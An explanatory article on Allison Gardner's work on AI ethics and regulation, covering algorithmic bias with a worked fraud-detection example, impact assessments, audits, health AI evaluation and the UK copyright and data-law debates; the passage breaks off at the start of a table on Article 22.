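# Allison Gardner on AI Ethics and Regulation

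## Gardner's career and the argument about biased algorithms

Allison Gardner is a British data scientist and Labour politician who has been Member of Parliament for Stoke-on-Trent South since July 2024. Before entering Parliament, she taught and did research at Keele University, advised the health service on AI, and co-founded Women Leading in AI, which campaigns for AI regulation. Much of her public work concerns algorithmic bias, or systematic differences in how well an automated system works for different groups of people or how favourably it treats them.

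The subject belongs to AI ethics, which here means work on fairness, accountability, transparency and redress in AI systems now in use. The neighbouring field of AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over very capable ones. A Commons committee inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance, opened in October 2026, shows the difference in emphasis. Its first witnesses were former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Gardner usually gives more ordinary examples, such as a diagnostic tool that misses illness in women or hospital software that helps decide who gets a bed.

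### Career and offices

Gardner taught science in secondary schools for more than 25 years, according to Live Forever Club's *Allison Gardner*, and took a doctorate at the University of Manchester during that time. Her 2016 thesis was on predicting amyloid mutations, which are linked to the fibrous clumps that some proteins form when they misfold. At Keele she taught bioinformatics, the use of computing on biological data, and studied how machine learning could predict disease. She later directed the university's data science degree apprenticeship, in which students hold a job while they study. According to her author profile at The Conversation, she has also consulted for companies on the design of autonomous systems and served as a district councillor.

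She moved from Keele to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance to the health service, as a senior scientific adviser on AI. She won Stoke-on-Trent South from the Conservatives in the July 2024 general election, with a majority of 627. In debates since then, according to Westminster Brief's *Allison Gardner*, she has referred to her time at the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service and to her past work auditing the algorithms behind identification systems.

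Gardner sat on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, an official cross-party select committee of MPs that questions ministers and publishes reports, from 21 October 2024 until 11 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Dr Allison Gardner*. By the time she left, the committee had lost most of its formal reach over AI. UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) explains that the government announced in July that it would abolish the science department and split its work among three others. The committee continues as the Science and Technology Committee, and Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that its official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science.

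An all-party parliamentary group is an informal group of MPs and peers with a shared interest and no official powers. Gardner co-chairs the one on AI with the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, according to the group's June brochure, APPG AI (2026). She has also said that she chaired the all-party group on digital identity, but that evidence is older, from a debate on 8 December 2025.

### Women Leading in AI

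Gardner founded Women Leading in AI in 2018 with Ivana Bartoletti, a privacy specialist, and Reema Patel, who worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI. The three knew one another through the Fabian Society, a think tank on the British left. RegHorizon's *Ivana Bartoletti* dates the launch to May of that year.

Gardner described the founding in a 2020 interview, Response-ability's *Dr Allison Gardiner*. Researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had been showing how badly some systems treated women and people with darker skin. People were already discussing regulation, but Gardner thought many of the policy people involved did not understand the technology and too readily accepted that AI was a "black box" whose workings nobody could explain. She thought they needed to hear from someone who built machine learning models. Bartoletti proposed doing something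 about it, and they settled on a conference with only women speakers.

The group wanted to press for regulation and to give women in the field a network where they could speak and help one another advance. Its annual conference was free, and it stayed out of party politics, although Gardner and Patel were both councillors. Its contacts at Westminster included the all-party group on AI that Gardner now co-chairs. The network also published a report with recommendations.

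Gardner told Response-ability that the black-box excuse had been "pretty much debunked". That is fair for many of the scoring tools that public bodies use, because an analyst can list their inputs and weights, but too strong for large neural networks, whose internal workings researchers can still explain only in part.

### How bias enters a system

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office runs a fraud-detection tool on two groups of 1,000 claimants. In each group, 100 people have committed fraud and 900 have not. The tool detects 80 of the 100 fraud cases in each group, but it also flags 45 innocent people in Group A and 135 in Group B. The false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people flagged, is 5% (45/900) for Group A and 15% (135/900) for Group B. An honest claimant in Group B is therefore three times as likely to face an investigation.

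| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fraud cases found | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Innocent people flagged | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 | 180 of 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 63% | 53% |

An office that looked only at the combined results would learn that the tool finds 80% of fraud and classifies 89% of claimants correctly. It would see the gap only if it split the results by group, which statisticians call disaggregation.

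Even then, somebody has to choose which gap matters. If Group B had contained 200 real cases instead of 100, and the tool had found 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5%, it would have flagged 160 guilty people and 40 innocent ones. The two groups would then have had equal false positive rates, but 20% of the flags in Group B would have been wrong, compared with 36% in Group A. When fraud is more common in one group, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise both the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong while finding the same share of fraud in each group.

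The table does not show where Group B's extra 90 wrong flags came from. They could have come from any stage of the work, starting with the choice of problem. Gardner advises developers to ask whether the problem they have picked is itself biased, and which problems they never thought of addressing. If an office builds a tool to find overpaid claimants but none to find people who receive less than they are owed, it has decided who will bear the mistakes before anyone collects data.

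Gardner wants developers to check who is in their data and where it comes from. She would have them count the proportions by sex, ethnicity and age, and then by combinations of these, because a dataset can include enough women and enough Black patients but very few Black women. The origin matters because records from one town may not represent another well. She told Response-ability that sellers who advertise a "fully de-biased dataset" show that they do not understand the subject.

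Labels are the answers attached to past cases, here "fraud" or "no fraud", and developers fit the model to them. If investigators used to check Group B twice as often, they will have found more of its fraud, and the records will make Group B look more dishonest than it is. The same problem occurs in medicine. Gardner points out that heart attacks can show different symptoms in Black women, and that doctors sometimes miss them. Each missed case may be recorded as a healthy patient. Testing may not reveal these faults, because a model will score well when its output is compared with the same faulty labels. In practice, the benefits office would have no better labels to test against, since it would know only about the fraud its investigators had looked for.

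Developers make a series of smaller decisions during design, starting with which features, such as age, address or occupation, the model will use. An address may stand in for ethnicity even after they have removed ethnicity. They try to keep the number of features low, because a model with too many can fit patterns that exist only by chance, a fault called overfitting. They also decide how to handle missing and incorrect values. Then they set a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a claimant. With a higher threshold, the tool flags fewer innocent people but misses more fraud.

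Gardner gave a conference talk on how a carefully built system can still go wrong in use. The talk, whose abstract appears in Response-ability's *Dr Allison Gardner*, covers screen design, the procedures around the tool and the effect on staff skills. One of her examples is a diagnostic system for childhood diseases that did better than trainee doctors but worse than senior ones. She argues that trainees who defer to it will improve at first but may never become good enough to overrule it.

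### The workforce argument

Gardner attributes many of these faults to a lack of diversity among the people who do the work, which she told Response-ability was "one of the fundamental reasons" for the errors in machine learning. The reasoning is that every stage depends on somebody thinking to ask a question, and people ask about what they know, so a team will not check for a difference that none of its members knows about. For example, she said that conference audiences still looked surprised when she told them that electrical traces can differ between male and female patients.

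She had made a related point in 2019 at Chatham House, the foreign affairs institute. She said that women were the group most likely to suffer from badly made AI and so had to be "part of the discussion and solution", as quoted in Keele University's *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House*. In the 2020 interview she also rejected the usual remedy of encouraging more women to apply. She argued that women were among the first programmers and that the field later pushed them out. She said the question to ask was why men stay in it and women leave.

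Women are underrepresented in AI, and the gap shows little sign of closing. A 2018 study of 4,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences found that 12% were women, according to The Conversation's *The AI industry is on the verge of becoming another boys' club*. In Europe's wider technology workforce, women's share of jobs has fallen from 22% to 19% since 2023, according to World Economic Forum figures cited in Elsevier Faculty Hub's *Gosia Warminska-Marczak on Inclusive AI in Medical Education*. The two figures cover different populations, so they can't be combined into a trend, and they aren't evidence of whether the gap causes biased systems.

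Evidence on that causal question is thin and gives Gardner partial support at best. Buolamwini and Gebru, whose work she cites, audited finished products and did not compare the teams that built them. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). They had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores, and randomly varied the conditions, including the quality of the training data. Most of the bias in the predictions came from biased data. The experiment produced no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code than their colleagues. But engineers from the same demographic group tended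 to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them.

That last result gives some support to Gardner's claim, which is about mixed teams more than about any one member. The engineers in the experiment also worked on a fixed problem, whereas she expects diversity to help most in choosing problems and questioning data. In the benefits office, a colleague from Group B might well know that investigators had singled the group out, and so distrust the labels. But anyone could find the gap between 5% and 15% by running the figures by group, and that would be the only way to see it.

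One objection is that hiring diverse teams cannot replace testing and law. A diverse team may be under pressure to ship, may lack the power to stop a product, or may never see what a customer does with it. One of Gardner's own examples supports this objection. The developers of an American bed-management system had tried hard to make it fair, she said, but it still discriminated against Black and Asian patients. The hospital found the fault because it was monitoring the results. Her co-founder Bartoletti has since told TechRound that bias is a matter of design and not of diversity alone. *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, considers who was missing when people made the decisions and also calls for a named person to answer for risks once a system is running.

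Gardner accepts that hiring is not enough, but she still calls for diverse teams. She told Response-ability, speaking of the effort to make computing less male, "we haven't won that battle. And we're not going to win it." She then asked how all-male teams could be made to design well, and her first answer was that they would have to become diverse to get funding. To sell their products, they should also have to show results by group and build in safeguards that customers cannot switch off. She wanted regulation to back all this, including a legal requirement for diverse teams, which she expected to stimulate innovation because such teams would think of more problems to solve.

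Testing also has sceptics. Elisabeth Kelan, a professor at Essex, interviewed AI experts about recruitment software and found that almost all of them thought bias could be fixed through better data, audits or hiding an applicant's gender from the system. University of Essex's *No quick tech fix for AI bias against women job applicants* (2024) reports that Kelan did not share their confidence. Faulty labels are one reason for doubt, since errors in the records an audit relies on can make its results wrong.

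In 2020, Gardner's preferred way to tackle biased algorithms was to put conditions on research funding. She complained that applicants for health AI grants did not have to address a lack of diversity in their teams, break down their data by sex and other characteristics, or show that their tools were explainable. She wanted funders to reject applicants who could not show they were combating discrimination. An all-male team could meet the data and explainability requirements without hiring anyone.

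## Proposals for checking algorithms before and after they are used

Conditions on research grants would not cover software that a council or government department buys from a supplier. Women Leading in AI had published a broader programme, *10 Principles of Responsible AI*, in 2019 and launched it in Parliament. Two inventories of ethics guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, credit the report to the network without naming individual authors.

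### The 2019 report

Best Practice AI's *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI*, a consultancy's account of the launch, lists all ten recommendations. They are specific measures, despite the word "principles" in the title, and most would need government action.

| Recommendation | Position in the UK at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Regulate the deployment of AI as the state regulates medicines | No general scheme, though medical device law covers many diagnostic tools |
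| Set up an AI regulator to work with the data protection and data ethics bodies | Not adopted; existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields |
| Create a Certificate of Fairness, with a kite mark to display it | Not adopted |
| Make algorithmic impact assessments compulsory where a system significantly affects individuals | No general duty; data protection law requires a narrower assessment |
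| Make public bodies tell people when a machine decides, explain the decision and say what would change it | Data protection law and a government register go part of the way |
| Reduce liability for companies that hold the certificate | Not adopted |
| Make employers publish AI's effect on their workforce and offer retraining | Not adopted |
| Make employers pay into a digital skills fund for staff they cannot redeploy | Not adopted |
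| Carry out an audit of the skills needed for AI | Government research on AI skills goes part of the way |
| Set up training to fill the gaps, including ethics and a programme for young women and other underrepresented groups | Conversion courses go part of the way |

The conversion courses are master's degrees. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, a minister presented them as a way to improve diversity. Gardner still campaigns on skills. She backed a professional framework for AI that would value ethics, transparency and inclusion as highly as technical skill in the *Gender diversity in the tech sector report 2025* (2025) from BCS, the professional body for computing.

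The demand that public bodies explain machine decisions has come closest to adoption. Data protection law already gave people a right to information about the logic of some decisions made about them without meaningful human involvement. The government has also published 125 records of its algorithmic tools, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. But these records describe the tools in general, while Women Leading in AI wanted each citizen to learn what would have to change to get a different result, for example that a benefits claim would have gone through if two addresses had matched.

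A more ambitious proposal was to regulate algorithms like medicines. A drug company tests a new medicine in stages, and a regulator examines the evidence before anyone can sell it. Doctors and patients then report side effects, and the regulator can withdraw the product. Similarly, the benefits office in the earlier example might test its fraud tool on old cases, then on a few live ones with staff checking every flag, and submit the results for each group to a regulator before using it widely. In *AI bias*, Belenguer (2022) also looked to the pharmaceutical industry for ways to deal with discriminatory systems.

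The comparison with medicines is imperfect. A medicine stays the same after approval, but a supplier may update its software every month, and a tool that works in one town may do badly in another. A regulator would have to decide which changes needed new approval and create a simpler approval process for low-risk tools, since few councils would run a clinical-style trial for a chatbot.

The proposed regulator would audit algorithms, investigate complaints from individuals, and fine organisations that broke data protection, equality or human rights law. These powers matter together because a claimant with a biased score may have complaints about both data protection and discrimination arising from the same decision. At the launch, Sue Daley of the trade body techUK urged the government to consider building any regulator from an existing institution to avoid duplication. The Labour MP Jo Stevens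 said time had run out for large technology companies to regulate themselves.

The certificate would work rather like food labelling. Each industry would define its own criteria, and a company that met them could display the mark and would face reduced liability. This would give companies a reason to apply, but an industry that sets its own criteria has an interest in making them easy to meet. Reduced liability also means that someone harmed by a certified tool might recover less compensation than someone harmed by an uncertified one. That fits badly with Gardner's later work, which is about helping people get mistakes put right.

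### How an impact assessment works

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented review of whom an automated system may affect, what harm it may do and how the organisation will limit that harm. Procedures vary. Canada's government has required one for many of its own systems since 2019, under a directive that AlgorithmWatch lists as binding. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, and the resulting score places it in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human making the final decision.

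Staff at the benefits office would first describe the fraud tool's purpose, its data, the people it scores and what happens to those it flags. They would then list possible harms, such as stopped payments, and test the tool on each group. They should find the gap in false positive rates between Group A and Group B in these tests. They would propose a remedy, perhaps new labels or a ban on stopping payments before an investigator has looked at the case. Someone outside the team would review their work and approve the tool, attach conditions or reject it. The office would publish the result and repeat the process whenever the tool or its use changed.

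*Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* (Gardner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a review of this kind that had real consequences, although it covered research grants. This was the ethics procedure of Horizon 2020, the European Union's €79 billion research fund. Applicants assessed their own projects, and ethics experts or trained staff then screened the applications. Projects that raised serious issues went to a fuller assessment. The reviewers could write requirements into the grant agreement and check on them during the project. If a project breached the ethics principles, an audit could lead the funder to cut or end the grant.

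Gardner and colleagues wanted AI funders to borrow from this. Applicants would write a "Trustworthy AI Statement" covering the reason for using AI, the data, the team's make-up, the groups at risk of bias and the plans for deployment. Funders would put AI ethicists on review panels or set up ethics boards. As evidence that small procedural changes can work, the paper cites orchestras that auditioned musicians behind a screen, where women's share of players rose from 5% to 35%. That rise took decades, during which much else changed for working women, so the screens can't account for all of it. Screens also work by hiding information from the people deciding, so they don't depend, as a statement would, on those people reading a document carefully.

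Many impact assessments lack the features that made the Horizon procedure effective. When the team that wants to launch a tool also answers the assessment's questions, it can understate serious harms. If the organisation doesn't publish the answers, claimants and researchers cannot dispute them. And if a reviewer can only advise, the organisation may launch the tool even after the reviewer finds a fault.

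British law has a partial equivalent in the data protection impact assessment, which organisations must complete before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The organisation does the assessment itself and has no general duty to publish it. It must consult the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, only if it cannot reduce a high risk. Gardner and colleagues mention a proposal to extend the assessment into a full algorithmic impact assessment. In guidelines on buying AI issued in June 2020, the government took a step towards this by telling departments to do an equality impact assessment alongside the data protection one, according to Parallel Parliament.

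### Standards and audits

Without agreed methods, each organisation can choose tests that its system is likely to pass. A technical standard sets out an agreed method and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. While at Keele, Gardner worked on P7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from IEEE, the international engineering association. JUMP's speaker biography of her describes P7003 as a framework for algorithmic impact assessments. The P marks a project still in preparation, and IEEE published the finished standard in January 2025 as IEEE 7003-2024.

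A developer who follows the standard keeps a "bias profile", a running record of the decisions that could introduce bias and the reasons for them. The developer identifies the people the system will affect, checks whether the data represent them, and chooses suitable data for testing. The standard also covers the limits of a system's use and how users interpret its results. For example, the maker of the fraud tool might have to state that it tested the tool only on claimants from one region, and warn staff that a flag is a reason to look at a case and does not prove fraud. After launch, the developer watches for drift, which happens when the population or its behaviour comes to differ from the data used to build the model.

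Gardner's biographies at The Conversation and ForHumanity also mention standards work with BSI, the British standards body, but neither names a standard or describes what she did.

Gardner shares the usual objection to such standards, which is that nobody has to follow them. In 2021, she and colleagues wrote that principles, frameworks and standards were not enough to prevent biased systems without statutory requirements. A buyer can partly make up for this by writing a standard into a contract, which may be quicker than waiting for Parliament. Even then, IEEE 7003 is mainly about process, so a supplier could record the gap between the two groups, explain why it had accepted the gap, and still sell the tool. Someone else would have to set the largest acceptable gap.

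An algorithm audit checks a system's data, design and results against stated criteria, and is ideally done by someone independent of its maker. It can take place long after launch, when there are real decisions to examine. Auditors of the fraud tool could also address the faulty labels by investigating a random sample of claimants from both groups, including people the tool had not flagged. That would show how much fraud each group commits, but it would also mean investigating many honest people.

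Gardner and colleagues wrote that auditing had "yet to reach maturity" but was highly likely to become a standard requirement. They pointed to frameworks from the Information Commissioner's Office and ForHumanity, where Gardner is a fellow. They also cited an analysis that found the Commissioner's guidance not robust enough for meaningful use on AI. Independence is another difficulty, because an auditor who depends on the developer for fees and access has a reason to be lenient.

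### A mark on government services that use AI

In *Don't write off algorithms*, a September 2020 article for The Conversation, Gardner proposed a measure for people affected by algorithms, whereas impact assessments and audits are largely work for specialists. She and Women Leading in AI wanted an "AI Infomark" on every app, website or document connected with a government service, system or decision that used AI. The mark would direct people to information about how the AI worked and its possible impact and risks.

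The idea arose from a series of public failures. In August 2020 the government dropped the algorithm that had set A-level grades when pupils could not sit exams. The Home Office suspended a tool for sorting visa applications after a legal challenge, and South Wales Police lost an appeal case over facial recognition. Around the same time, several councils withdrew algorithms used in child welfare, and West Midlands Police suspended a system for predicting serious violence on the advice of its ethics committee.

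Gardner concluded that public awareness of a bad system could change what government did. She wrote that Britain had still got many things wrong despite having guidelines and several expert advisory bodies. She thought new laws could help but would come slowly and face heavy lobbying, so she wanted "quicker nudges" as well. A claimant refused a benefit would learn from a mark on the letter that software had played a part. The linked page might show that the tool relied on employment records, and the claimant could then point out that theirs were out of date. Gardner hoped that the prospect of such challenges would make departments more careful from the start.

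Unlike the kite mark of 2019, which would have shown that a system had passed a test, the Infomark would show only that a system used AI. Some people would probably still take it for a seal of approval. Under Gardner's plan, a licensing chatbot would carry the same mark as a decision on disability support, so the mark could become so common that nobody noticed it, as has happened with cookie notices on websites.

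The same article praises some uses of AI, including street lighting in Glasgow that responds to sensors and drones that inspect 7,200 miles of power lines. Gardner objected to its use in high-impact cases such as grades and visas, for which she thought the technology was not good enough. One of her low-risk examples is less clear-cut. The agency that oversees MOT vehicle tests used AI to give garages risk scores, which halved its enforcement visits, but a garage owner given a wrong score would have grounds for complaint.

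### Recourse and redress

In *Responsibility, Recourse, and Redress*, Gardner (2022) explained why the A-level protest had worked. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had told people that the algorithm existed and how it worked. The results arrived on a single day, so thousands of students saw the damage at once. Schools, parents and universities also had an interest in the outcome. The students were well educated, and many came from supportive homes.

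Gardner contrasted them with a hypothetical person whose disability support depends on an algorithm. A junior administrator makes the final decision but defers to the software, a tendency known as automation bias, so the decision is in effect automated. The claimant may not know that an algorithm was used, which would make it impossible to challenge, and may be too ill, poor or busy to investigate.

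Recourse is a way to challenge a decision, and redress is the correction or compensation that follows a successful challenge. Gardner argued that work on AI ethics, including standards and regulation, had neglected both. According to the *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2022) to the same issue of the magazine, she wanted AI systems and the rules for them designed around citizens, so that people could act when things went wrong. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* similarly calls for formal routes to compensation or correction that everyone harmed can use.

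By this reasoning, the Infomark would remove only the first obstacle. The disability claimant would know about the algorithm but would still need time, advice and an official with the power to reverse the decision. Even with better advice, an honest claimant in Group B can show that one flag was wrong but cannot see the pattern across the group, so a good complaints system would still need audits.

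### Evaluating AI for health and care

Britain comes closest to the medicines model of 2019 in health, where Gardner worked at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees the safety and performance of medical devices, which include much diagnostic software. The Health Research Authority reviews research involving patients and their data. NICE judges whether a technology helps patients enough to justify its cost, and the Care Quality Commission inspects organisations that provide care in England. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, where Gardner has said she also worked, combines guidance from all four for developers and for the hospitals and surgeries that buy their products. It gives advice but does not approve products.

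Developers have to show that a tool is safe and useful as well as accurate. A tool might spot a disease correctly and still do no good if doctors would have found it anyway or have no treatment to offer. The NHS code of conduct for data-driven technology, as Gardner and colleagues describe it, therefore has separate sections on technical assurance, clinical safety and evidence of benefit. NICE's evidence framework, which it extended to AI in 2022, sorts products by risk and requires stronger evidence for those that diagnose or guide treatment than for those that only help a service run. NICE also looks for evidence that the benefits appear in ordinary practice, because a tool that works well in a research hospital may work badly in a busy clinic with older scanners.

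In a March 2023 interview with Intelligent Health, Gardner said that AI could help to tackle health inequalities but could also build existing biases into care. Her 2021 paper gives the example of an American algorithm that chose patients for extra nursing and more doctor's appointments, using the cost of past care as a measure of need. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. This cut the number of Black patients chosen by more than half. A test of how well the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

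QCovid, a British tool that estimated adults' risk of hospital admission or death from Covid-19, shows how hard it is to know which groups to check. Its developers compared its performance on men and women and found little difference. Gardner and colleagues praised them for making this comparison, which they said was still rare. The committee advising on vaccines used QCovid to decide who should have priority. One of its members later said that the tool probably underestimated the risk to people with rare diseases, especially younger people. Some vulnerable people had also shielded so carefully that they were never exposed to the virus, so the data could make their risk look lower than it was. Gardner and colleagues noted that nobody had verified this bias.

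Some faults in an algorithm appear only once it is in use. Stanford Medicine, in California, used an algorithm to decide which staff should get the first Covid vaccines, and it put senior doctors with little patient contact ahead of junior doctors treating Covid patients. The junior doctors were young and the data listed no fixed location for them, so the algorithm gave them low scores. They protested, and the hospital apologised and changed its policy. The doctors could see at once who was getting the vaccine, but patients can rarely see how software has ranked them.

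Hospitals therefore need to keep checking results by group after they adopt a tool. Under NICE's framework, the developer and the buyer should agree on how they will track performance over time, but the hospital has to collect the figures and have staff who can interpret them. There are also gaps between what the regulators cover. A program that analyses scans is normally a medical device, but one that only allocates beds may not be, so the devices regulator might never examine it. Gardner described an American bed-management system of this second kind.

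## Data law, copyright and automated decisions in Parliament

When Gardner entered the Commons in 2024, ministers were considering whether to let AI developers copy other people's work without a licence. They were also rewriting the rules on automated decisions about people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addressed both issues.

### Copyright and the opt-out

British law already allows copying for computer analysis without a licence, but only for non-commercial research by someone with lawful access to the work. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on a wider text and data mining exception, which would also have covered commercial AI training but let copyright owners opt out. Chris Bryant, the minister, presented the consultation to MPs in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

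A novelist could opt out by putting a machine-readable notice on her website to block crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically). The notice would not protect copies of her book on other people's sites, or recover copies that developers had already taken. She would also have to know that the exception existed. Under a licensing system, the developer has to get permission first, and an owner who does nothing keeps her rights.

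Gardner argued for licensing in a speech on 27 January 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025). She asked the government to keep existing copyright law, require developers of generative AI to seek licences, and apply these rules to every generative AI model marketed in the UK. Developers would also have to disclose their training data in a form that artists and regulators could use, so that artists could seek redress. She allowed for "a possible caveat for academic research".

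That caveat would matter mainly at the edge of the existing research exception, for example when a company sells a model that began as a university project. Gardner worried about the same loophole in data protection, where she feared AI companies would pass off commercial development as research. In May 2025 she spoke for two amendments from Chi Onwurah, who chaired her select committee. One would have defined scientific research, and the other would have made people who reuse personal data for research publish where it came from. Neither amendment appears among the changes Hansard (2025) lists for that day.

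At a joint hearing of two select committees on 4 February 2025, Gardner suggested to a witness that disclosure alone may not help artists much. She quoted the composer and campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who had asked what use it was to know about the copying "if you cannot do anything about it". According to Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Gardner*, she then asked whether transparency was a compromise that would allow unrestricted training. She also asked what transparency would cost developers.

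### The model collapse argument

In her January speech, Gardner also argued that copyright protects the AI industry itself. For her doctorate, she had built a small, high-quality dataset instead of collecting everything relevant she could find. She risked having too little data for a reliable model, but the model worked better than expected. She compared Britain's creative work to gold and asked why a country would give it away.

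The doctoral example supports careful selection, but it does not apply easily to large language models, which need enormous quantities of text as well as good text. The gold comparison also has a weakness, because training on a novel does not use it up as mining uses up a gold deposit. Her concern makes more sense when applied to new work, which writers may stop producing if they cannot earn a living from it.

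She warned that developers could use up all publicly available human-written text between 2026 and 2032, possibly as early as the following year. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) projected the same dates in *Will we run out of data?*, estimating when training datasets would grow as large as the whole stock of public human text. After that, developers could still reuse the text, but they could no longer improve their models simply by adding more of it.

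Gardner said that a shortage would risk model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. In a simple example of how this happens, a researcher draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The researcher then draws the next 100 numbers from the new curve and repeats the process.

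The maximum likelihood estimate of variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n for n numbers. With 100 numbers the factor is 0.99. If the original variance is V, the expected variance after t rounds is

V × 0.99^t

After 100 rounds, that leaves about 37% of V on average. A typical run ends lower, at around 13%, because a few runs that keep a wide spread pull up the average. Unusual values disappear first. In a language model, these might correspond to rare words, minority dialects or uncommon facts.

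The result is very different if real data stays in the mix. If 50 of the 100 numbers in each round are fresh draws from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 99% of V and stays there.

Experiments on real models show a similar pattern. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by the previous version, and its performance got worse. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed within a limit when the output was added to it.

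Developers are in the second position, since they still have their older collections of human writing. They also filter new material and train on generated answers that a computer can check, such as programs that pass their tests. Models continued to improve through 2026, especially in mathematics and programming, even as machine-written text spread across the web. So far, developers have been able to avoid the collapse that Gardner described.

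A narrower version of her argument is sound. In May 2025 she spoke of a "reductive spiral into mediocrity", and developers have no automatic test for whether a novel is any good. Models also need people to report new events. But much of the human writing online was never paid for, and licensing would do little to increase or protect it. Fairness is a stronger argument for paying artists, because it does not depend on whether models would deteriorate without them.

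She also said in May that a report had found 18% of Spotify's content to be AI-generated. Deezer, a rival streaming service, had published the same figure a few weeks earlier for new uploads to its own platform. 18% of new uploads is far fewer tracks than 18% of a whole catalogue.

### The copyright votes

MPs debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 7 May 2025. The government proposed new clause 16, which required an economic impact assessment, and new clause 17, which required a report within a year on licensing, transparency, technical solutions and developers' access to data. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), Gardner supported both. She pointed out that new clause 17 distinguished developers by size, from individuals to medium-sized businesses, but was vague about whether it did the same for copyright owners. She had in mind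 people early in their careers, like Ed Sheeran playing in his bedroom before he was famous. Bryant assured her that the report would treat developers and copyright owners in the same detail.

The Liberal Democrats' new clause 2 went further. It would have required ministers to make regulations compelling AI developers with UK links to follow British copyright law, even if they trained their models abroad. This was close to what Gardner had asked for in January. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party, who spoke just before her, appealed to Labour MPs who had said the right things to vote in line with their words.

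Gardner voted against the clause, which lost by 88 votes to 286. No Labour MP supported it, though 117 were absent, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025). Bryant argued that copyright law would stay exactly as strong, and that the government should settle the policy before legislating. He also asked which body would enforce such rules and how it would be funded. New clause 5, which MPs were debating at the same time, gave the job to the Information Commission, the successor to the data protection regulator, but did not specify how the work would be funded.

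The House of Lords repeatedly returned the Bill with amendments requiring developers to disclose their training data. The Commons rejected one version on 14 May by 294 votes to 168, as TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) records, and another on 3 June by 317 to 185. A week later, MPs instead offered the Lords a progress statement within six months. According to Vaz (2025), the Lords accepted on 11 June, and the Bill became law on 19 June.

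The final Act cut the time allowed for the promised report from a year to nine months. The government published it on the last permitted day, 18 March 2026, with a statement from the technology secretary, Kendall (2026). In evidence published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, had already conceded in January that starting with the opt-out as the preferred option was a mistake. The government confirmed in March that it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

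Gardner got her first request, that existing copyright law stay in place, but not compulsory disclosure, so an illustrator who suspects that a developer has copied her work may still be unable to prove it. Walker Morris' *Creative Industries under threat* (2026), a law firm summary, found no immediate legislation in the government's plans, only further consultations, taskforces and reviews. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, ministers are developing a pilot exchange to help creators license their work but will not intervene directly in the licensing market.

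### Voice and image

Copyright protects a recording or a photograph, but not the voice or face in it. Someone who trains a model to imitate a broadcaster may therefore be able to make new clips that contain no protected recording. In the May debate, Gardner mentioned the many TikTok videos that falsely appeared to feature David Attenborough, and asked whether the government's report would cover personality rights, meaning a person's legal control over the use of their voice and likeness. Bryant said he personally favoured acting on personality rights, and that the government would need to legislate "in the round".

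British law still has no robust right of this kind, as SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* explains. People can sometimes use other laws, for instance if an advertisement falsely suggests that a celebrity has endorsed a product. These laws are less useful to an unknown voice actor who loses work to an imitation of her voice. A new right would need limits to protect satire, news reporting and people who naturally sound like someone else.

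### Automated decisions

Clause 80 of the same Bill rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The article covers significant decisions, such as refusing a benefit or a loan, that software makes with no meaningful human involvement. The old version broadly prohibited these decisions, with three exceptions, while the new one broadly permits them, with safeguards. The table compares this change with amendments 41 to 46, whose text appears in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025).

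| | Old Article 22 | Clause 80 | Amendments 41 to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
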